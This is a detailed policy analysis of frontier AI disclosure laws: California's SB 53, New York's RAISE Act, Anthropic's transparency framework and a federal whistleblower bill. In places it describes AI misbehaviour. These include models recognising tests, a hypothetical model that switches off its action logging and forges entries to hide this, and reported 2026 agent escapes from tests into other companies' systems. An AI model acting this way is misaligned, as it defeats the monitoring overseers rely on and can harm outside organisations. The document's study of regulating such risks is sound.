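When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academic leaders to help the state find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version on 17 June. The draft's reviewers included Anderljung, Bengio, Toner and Narayanan, whose views on licensing differed widely.

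*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers would draw on companies' expertise, since companies know their models best, but someone independent could check the companies' claims.

Newsom's veto message had asked for a law based on evidence. When evidence is incomplete, acting early might mean imposing useless rules, while waiting might leave no time to act. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence includes predictions, simulations and comparisons with past technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended policies that would produce evidence, including public disclosure, outside testing and incident reports.

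Bommasani and colleagues based much of their case on history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and oil companies did sophisticated climate research and then misled the public about it. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels six months after its own task force heard that climate change could halt world economic growth. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they concluded that an industry should not be the only one to see and judge the evidence about its own products.

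The success stories they cite are harder to reconcile with a disclosure law. Officials evaluate toxicity studies for pesticides, building codes limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and federal rules require seat belts in new cars. In each case the government regulates the product itself, and the industry has survived. These examples support a duty of care, or even licensing, at least as well as they support disclosure. But officials can write a rule about stairs because they know which stairs are dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues described methods for testing AI models as "nascent and ad hoc", which makes an equivalent rule for AI difficult to write.

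Bommasani and his colleagues recommended that companies disclose more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how people use their models. An index he had also worked on gave major developers average scores of 31 percent for transparency about reducing risks and 15 percent for transparency about their models' effects. The scores depend on what the index measured, but they suggest that companies had room to disclose more.

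Bommasani and colleagues thought disclosure would be insufficient, because a company can disclose only what it knows. They also wanted outside researchers to test models, since outsiders are more numerous and varied than a company's staff and have no commercial stake in the result. Many companies' terms of service prohibited such research, so the researchers would need legal protection. The working group also suggested protecting employees who report a company for violating its own safety policy, even when it has broken no law. This would address the problem raised in the 2024 letter.

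For accidents, they proposed requiring developers to report a narrow set of serious harms, which officials could expand as they learned more, and letting users report voluntarily. They warned that people often fail to file reports even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines, and that reviewing reports costs money. The federal system for reporting cyberattacks was estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years.

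The group also had to answer the objection that disclosure exposes trade secrets, helps attackers and slows companies down. They replied that AI companies were so secretive that they could reveal much more without much harm. Companies had already produced much of the information for their own use, and competitors knew some of it. This argument is convincing for the first round of disclosure, but less so for later rounds, when companies have already published what is easiest to disclose.

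Free speech law also limits what disclosure rules can require. The group noted that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A company can state as fact which tests it ran and what they found. But the public would most like to know whether the results mean that the model is too dangerous to release, which is a matter of judgment.

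By June the group thought the evidence of risk had grown since its March draft. In April OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that they were needed. There was also new evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested, which could make the tests underestimate the danger. This weakened the case for any rule that relied on test results, including a license, though some readers might also take it as a reason to go beyond disclosure.

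In its release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as enacting the working group's recommendations. This put Wiener in a strong position, because Newsom would have to decide on a bill described as following advice he had requested. SB 53 had begun the year mostly as a bill to protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report accidents.

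### The missing safety reports

While the working group was revising its draft, two companies gave advocates an example of why voluntary promises might not be enough. In 2023 leading developers had promised the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new models. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer usually describes its safety tests.

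For several weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had found a dangerous ability, or whether it had looked for one. Some people defended Google by arguing that its promise did not require it to publish the report on the same day it released the model, which may be right. Both cases show that a company could publish a report late, or not at all, without breaking any law, though neither shows that the model was unsafe.

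Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". He wanted them to announce dangerous capabilities when they noticed them, to give society more time to prepare. If a model could explain a new route to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials would need to know at once.

A published report may not be useful. OpenAI had published the results of its biological tests of an earlier model, o1-preview, but an independent analyst could not tell from them whether the model met the company's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors companies' safety efforts, called most of their published plans for handling future risks "inadequate, barely better than nothing". This suggests that a law requiring publication would also need to specify what a report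 must contain.

Wildeford said the advocates were not telling companies what to do, only asking for the information needed to check whether the companies were telling the truth. Transformer, whose main funder, Open Philanthropy, also supports work on AI risk, called transparency "much lighter-touch than actual regulation". This argument was effective with legislators who had just watched SB 1047 fail, but making it meant admitting that the proposal left decisions about release to the companies.

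### The fight over a ban on state laws

Advocates also had to defend states' power to regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. This preemption would have covered disclosure laws as well as stricter ones, without putting a federal rule in their place.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led the Senate effort and tied the ban to federal broadband money. Supporters said fifty different sets of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it.

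The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, and so did seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Child safety groups campaigned against it, as did Encode, which sponsored both of Wiener's bills, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times in June that a ten-year ban was too blunt when AI was changing so quickly, and proposed a national transparency standard.

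Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter, five-year ban with Cruz and then abandoned the deal. She joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Cruz voted with the majority, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

The vote against the ban on state AI laws is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than its margin suggests. Many opponents wanted to protect state laws on child safety, musicians' voices or consumer fraud, and some disliked Congress overruling the states. Once the ban was certain to lose, senators also had little reason to keep supporting it. But the fight probably helped disclosure. It gave advocates a reason to choose modest state bills, since a bill as contentious as SB 1047 would have given the ban's supporters their best example of why it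 was needed. It also led some opponents of the ban, including Amodei, to propose a federal transparency law instead.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic turned that idea into a proposal six days after the vote. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) describes a framework that could be a state, federal or international law. It would cover only the largest developers, with possible thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer would have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and of harm from AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. It would also have to certify that it was following the plan and publish a summary of its tests and results when it released a model.

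The framework would also make it illegal for a company to lie about whether it was following its plan. Anthropic explained that existing whistleblower protections would then apply, because the employee would have a violation of law to report. This would solve part of the problem raised in the 2024 letter. An employee could report with legal protection that managers had lied about following the plan, but an employee who thought the plan itself was dangerously weak would have no violation to report. The working group's suggestion to cover good-faith reports about risks would have gone further.

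The proposals made between spring 2024 and summer 2025 overlap, but they differ over who should receive the information and who should check it.

| Proposal | Who receives the information | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, June 2024 | The board, regulators and an independent body; the public if those channels fail | Employees |
| Kolt and colleagues, April 2024 | The government; other developers and selected experts receive part of it | Officials and outside experts, perhaps with approved auditors |
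| Ball and Kokotajlo in TIME, October 2024 | The public | Employees, scientists and the public |
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | Mainly the public; the government for sensitive material | Outside evaluators, employees and the public |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | The public | The company certifies its own compliance; lying is illegal |

In 2024, Anthropic wanted stronger liability or similar incentives alongside disclosure. The core principles it published in July 2025 include neither. The company now stressed that rigid government standards would do harm because tests become outdated within months, and it described disclosure as an interim step while industry and governments worked out better standards.

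Anthropic also stood to benefit from the proposal. It already published a safety plan and system cards, so the law would have required little new work from it while binding any competitor that did less. The company pointed out that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. After the missing reports that spring, this was a reasonable concern, whatever the company's motives.

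Anthropic's most important claim was that disclosure could give policymakers "the evidence they need to determine if further regulation is warranted". A skeptic who expects the evidence to show no need for more rules can support disclosure, and so can a safety advocate who expects it to show that more are needed. Ball and Kokotajlo had already agreed on four measures in much the same way.

The companies would choose most of the tests that produced the evidence, which weakens the claim. The framework also doesn't specify what finding would justify further regulation, or who would decide. If a company reported that its model had passed every test, one legislator could conclude that disclosure was enough and another that the tests were too easy. Kolt and colleagues wanted officials with the technical skill to judge such reports for themselves, but Anthropic's core principles do not provide for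 such officials.

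## What do the disclosure laws of 2025 require?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a stronger bill, that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but negotiated a replacement text that closely follows California's law. Under both laws, the company decides whether its model is safe enough to release. The state can fine it for failing to make required disclosures, misleading the public or breaking its own safety plan.

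### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 covers two groups of companies, according to the final text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving computation from initial training to these later stages. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers.

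SB 1047 had exempted models whose compute cost less than $100 million. SB 53 replaces that test with one based on revenue, which is a fair measure of whether a company can afford the paperwork but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A new company with $3 billion from investors and no product could train a larger model than any of its competitors and have to publish little more than basic product information. Anthropic's July proposal had an alternative test of $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, which might have covered such a company. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up that earned its first $500 million in the spring of 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

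SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
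- the model evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's wording about oversight narrows its definition. If criminals direct a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, a human is overseeing it, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a separate category, with a damage threshold of $500 million. Under SB 53, neither a fall in a company's share price nor harm that builds up over many small incidents counts as property damage.

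Newsom had wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology. SB 53, which he signed, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes. SB 1047, which he vetoed, would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold itself, so SB 53 is less adaptable on this point.

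### What companies must publish

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, how it guards unreleased weights against theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

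SB 53 lists the topics a large developer's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about each. A company could probably satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them. But once it has published the framework, it has to follow it, because the attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This is the strongest part of the law, but it also encourages vague promises. A company is much more exposed to a lawsuit if it writes "we will not release a model that passes this test until we have done the following" than if it writes "we will consider appropriate safeguards". Any competent lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, and the law has no minimum standard to prevent it.

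Companies can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could apparently loosen a rule on 1 May, release a model under the looser rule on 2 May, and publish the change on 31 May. The public would get an explanation and critics could compare the two versions, but only after people had started using the model.

Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system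 card counts as the report if it contains all this.

For companies that already published system cards, the main change is that they must now publish them on time. A delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law for any large developer's model above the threshold. The law does less about reports that outsiders cannot interpret, such as OpenAI's report on o1-preview, because it requires only summaries and sets no level of detail.

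SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 gives officials no right to see the full version on request, though the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

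### What only the state receives

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of report. The first is a summary of any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, sent every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This partly addresses Kokotajlo's worry that the most powerful systems might exist for months before outsiders heard of them. But the duty covers only assessments the developer has made, so one that assessed little would have little to report, unless its framework had committed it to more.

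The second kind is the incident report, which smaller frontier developers must file too. Four things count as a critical safety incident:

1. someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
4. a model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior

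SB 53 therefore does not require a company to report the theft of its model weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, until somebody is hurt. Officials could still do something at the time of the theft, but they may not know about it. Only the fourth kind of incident is reportable before any harm, and reporting it depends on the company's own judgment that the risk has materially increased.

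A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and a note on whether it involved internal use. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The public does not see incident reports or internal-use summaries directly, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymized, combined information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 therefore requires public disclosure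 of plans and test summaries but confidential reporting of incidents, and the confidential reporting is closer to what Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024.

### Employees, penalties and enforcement

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign contracts that forbid it.

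Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, give each complainant monthly updates, and share complaints with directors and officers every quarter, except those the complaint accuses. An employee who sues must show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

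These protections are strong, but they cover far fewer people than those in SB 1047, which included contractors and advisers. A programmer who notices something alarming but doesn't work on safety is protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. The new protections don't cover anyone for going to a newspaper.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

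### New York's RAISE Act before and after signing

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already taken a different approach in June 2025, when it passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). The bill forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It also required the developer to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

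That was a duty of care much like SB 1047's, and in places it was tougher. The ban on deploying a dangerous model also covered a company's own use of it, apart from training, testing and legal compliance. The attorney general could have sought a court order, or fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, without waiting for harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have demanded the safety plan with redactions only where federal law required them. The bill also covered some models made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) if the compute cost more than $5 million. This partly answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models.

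In other respects the June bill was weaker than SB 1047. It did not require outside audits, a way to shut models down or checks on big cloud customers. It also gave employees no protection, although the version legislators first introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, contained a section on employees' rights.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will then pass changes, known as a chapter amendment. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm summary, legislators introduced the amendment to this bill on 6 January 2026, it passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the whole June text.

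The version now in New York's code, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), no longer includes the ban on releasing dangerous models, the duty to install safeguards, the court orders, the officials' access to the full safety plan or the clause on distilled models. It also lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 instead of 90 days after signing, which would have been in March 2026.

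The text that replaced the June version of the RAISE Act mostly matches SB 53 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It has the same thresholds, the same ten subjects for the framework, the same report with each model and the same four kinds of incident. Companies that only license, host or build on other developers' models have no duties under the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

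New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks. The announcement by the bill's sponsor, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, emphasizes most a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers will pay for through fees. The office can write rules, including further reporting and publication duties, so New York can require more information without passing a new law. Developers must describe how they handle the ten subjects "in detail", a phrase missing from SB 53, and must report incidents within 72 hours.

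One section of the new law requires large developers to register, which is the milder half of the "licensing or registration requirements" that Altman mentioned to the Senate in 2023. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file, renew it at least every two years, and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not safety, and the office has no power to turn a developer down for having a dangerous model. A company that ignored the requirement would owe $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees, while the smallest developer the rule covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in almost $1.4 million a day.

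### The three bills side by side

The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in 2024, with the two laws enacted since. "Dropped" marks a duty that SB 1047 contained and the later law does not.

| Duty | SB 1047, passed 2024 and vetoed | SB 53, signed September 2025 | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 and amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 |
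| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Published; had to reflect reasonable care | Published; the company chooses its content under ten headings | Same ten headings, "in detail" |
| Report with each model | Signed statement of compliance to the attorney general | Public summary of risk tests and results | Same as SB 53 |
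| Internal use | No use if an unreasonable risk remained | Ban dropped; confidential summaries to the state | Ban dropped; confidential summaries to the state |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required for copies the developer controls | Dropped | Dropped |
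| Checks on big cloud customers | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Safety staff only | Dropped; general state law applies |
| Registration | None | None | Every two years, with a fee |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10 percent of training compute cost, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million, with no harm needed | $1 million, with no harm needed |
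| Can the state require a level of safety? | Yes: reasonable care, as a court would judge it | No | No |
| Can the state stop a release? | Yes, through a court order | No | No |

SB 1047 is stricter than SB 53 in the last two rows of the table, and the law firm Goodwin calls it a stricter version of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But the later laws are stricter about information. They require large developers to tell the public what their tests found whenever they release a model, and to report regularly on models that the public cannot use. Their fines are smaller but easier to impose, because the attorney general need not wait for harm and a missing report is much simpler to prove than a lack of reasonable care.

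The California and New York laws both keep the idea of the earlier duty of care, but only in their findings. In nearly identical words, each legislature found that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. These findings explain the purpose of the laws and impose no obligations.

In June 2025, the same month that Newsom's experts recommended transparency, both houses of the New York legislature were still willing to pass a bill that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban was removed in negotiations with the governor after the legislature had voted.

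### One escape under both laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue has an unreleased model that its own staff use in San Francisco and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, engineers discover that the model, while doing routine programming, switched off part of the system that records its actions and forged entries to cover the gap. Nobody has been hurt.

The company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. Because there are no injuries, only the deception category can apply, and the forged entries probably satisfy its first condition. If the model had bypassed its restrictions without misleading anyone, the company might have nothing to report. It would also have nothing to report if this had happened in a test of whether the model would deceive its overseers. Finally, the behavior must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A cautious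 company would say that a model able to hide its actions from its developer meets this condition, but a less cautious one might call the behavior a software fault with no conceivable path to fifty deaths, and no official would know that the question had come up.

Assume the company decides on the first morning that the event qualifies. It then faces these dates.

| Date | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
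| 2 March, 9 a.m. | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | Nothing due | Report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| 16 March | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | Nothing further due |
| 31 March, on a calendar-quarter schedule | Send a summary of any new assessment of internal-use risk | The same |
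| January 2028 | The state's yearly report may include the incident, without the company's name | The same |

New York's deadline runs from the moment the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not reached a firm conclusion. A month-long internal inquiry would not postpone the deadline if the facts were clear on the first day. But the RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If the San Francisco staff had been this model's only users, and had run it on computers outside New York, the Act would probably not have applied.

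The public would see nothing on any of these dates. People outside the company and the two agencies might learn in January 2028, ten months later, that an unnamed developer had reported an incident of this kind. They might find out sooner if an official shared the report and somebody talked about it, or if the company released the model. The release report would have to summarize the risk assessments, and the company would be making a false statement if it wrote that its monitoring had never failed. It could still release the model on 2 March if its framework allowed this.

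The company could be fined up to $1 million for missing the California deadline, and up to another $1 million for missing New York's if it was a first violation. Together, the maximum fines equal about nine hours of its revenue. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have the same deadlines but would face no fine under either law.

Under the RAISE Act as it passed in June 2025, the company would have had fewer ways to avoid reporting. The act counted a critical failure of any technical control as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not deception was involved. The theft or escape of the weights would have counted under the same condition, even if no one was injured. The deadline was also 72 hours, but missing it could have cost the company $10 million, and the attorney general could have asked a court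 to stop the company from using the model.

### The federal whistleblower bill

Officials in the example depend on the company's own account of what happened. The other likely source is one of the engineers. In California, SB 53 protects her if handling such risks is part of her job. The RAISE Act doesn't protect her, but New York's general whistleblower law is better than most. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes state laws for mostly protecting only reports of legal violations, and New York is the only state it excepts. Elsewhere she might have no protection unless the company had broken a law.

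Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 to fill this gap nationally. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also protect reports of violations of federal law and of security weaknesses that could let outsiders, such as foreign governments, steal AI technology. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, could report inside the company or to the government, and would keep their right to a court hearing even if they had signed an arbitration clause in advance.

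Sayidali and colleagues compare the bill favorably with SB 53, which they say protects safety warnings only when the risk reaches the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That is true of warnings about danger, but SB 53 also protects employees who report that the company broke the disclosure rules, for instance by lying about its framework. They add that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and that courts have not read it to require an imminent catastrophe. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government could not have been sure that the law protected her.

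The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as covering current and former employees and independent contractors, who would have six years to bring a claim. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting securities fraud. It would place no other requirements on AI companies, such as publishing information, running tests or reporting accidents.

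Grassley's bill has support from both parties but has made little progress. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate failed to open debate on its version of the defense bill in a 50–46 vote on 14 July because of disagreements unrelated to AI, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

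In the House, a draft package from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, contained its own whistleblower protections. According to Trahan's office, it would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte had also co-sponsored Grassley's bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Grassley will lose his chairmanship in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by the end of this Congress will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

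## Can disclosure do what licensing was meant to do?

A disclosure law gives nobody the power to refuse or withdraw permission, so it reduces risk only if somebody reads what companies publish and acts on it. SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organizations' computers. Those incidents are the best evidence so far of what disclosure can do.

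### How disclosure is supposed to work

Supporters expect disclosure to let outsiders catch a company's mistakes, let the state hold the company to its promises, alert officials when something goes wrong, and give lawmakers the evidence and expertise to write stricter rules later. Each of these benefits depends on conditions that a disclosure law can't guarantee.

Outsiders sometimes notice what a company's own testers miss. In 2025 OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and Transformer suggested that outside experts might have spotted it. But experts need enough detail about a company's testing, and before SB 53 they rarely got it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* compared seven leading models and found that only Meta described its testing in enough detail for others to verify. Companies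 also updated their models without updating the documentation. The reports SB 53 requires should at least keep the documentation current, though they only have to summarize the tests.

A company's safety promise is enforceable only if it is specific enough to break, someone learns of the breach, and the attorney general thinks the case is worth bringing. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, warned in 2025 that companies would probably break their safety policies "at least in spirit" if AI became very dangerous within a few years, because they would not have time to prepare safeguards. Fines give a company a reason to follow the wording of its plan, but a court can do little if the company follows the wording while defeating the plan's purpose.

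A warning to the state helps only if the company notices the problem, the law requires the company to report it, and the officials who receive the report understand it and can respond. Under SB 53, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot stop a model. It could still alert other agencies, which might, for example, tell hospitals to patch vulnerable software.

### Preparing to regulate

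The argument about evidence and expertise matters most to people who might otherwise want licensing, because it treats disclosure as preparation for stronger rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay published that April, make the fullest case for it. They start from four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
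- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to limit its risks.
- Governments will inevitably oversee a technology with that much military importance.
- Building the capacity to oversee it will take years.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on being able to write good ones later.

Winter and Bullock object to early licensing because, they argue, governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to change laws. One of their examples is a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. The other is SB 1047's $100 million cost floor. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a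 law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can.

They want companies to publish what is safe to publish and send more sensitive information to federal officials. Audits would come next, to check both whether a company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. They would also protect whistleblowers, pay government experts more, and give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, a firm legal basis and more money. They think the burden on companies would be tiny. The federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

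Winter and Bullock say that the stakes would justify spending on preparation even with a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. The same reasoning could justify a license that had a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. They avoid this conclusion by giving lost innovation more weight than public spending, so their dispute with supporters of licensing is largely about how much useful work a license would delay. They rely on the rule of thumb, which they admit is rough, that new technologies usually benefit society in the long run. That rule gives weak support here because their own first assumption is that AI may be unlike most technologies.

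Their argument about the abuse of power is stronger. They left broad emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against its opponents. Their example is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. An official who could revoke a company's license could punish it in a similar way.

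The biggest gap is between Winter and Bullock's plan and existing laws. They say states generally can't process detailed safety reports securely or make much use of them, and the federal government has abandoned its reporting rule. A state could therefore collect documents for years without becoming much better at regulating AI. Their plan also needs somebody to decide when the evidence is strong enough. They mention rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, which would settle that question in advance, but neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act contains such a rule.

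They also argue that people who want stricter measures than disclosure, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development, should support capacity-building in the meantime, because those measures had no realistic chance of passing soon. This is persuasive as long as the disclosure law doesn't use up lawmakers' willingness to act.

### Four objections and their replies

A company can publish a poor plan and still comply with SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The counterargument is that publishing a bad plan does less harm than keeping it secret, because critics can compare it with competitors' plans and legislators can see what is missing.

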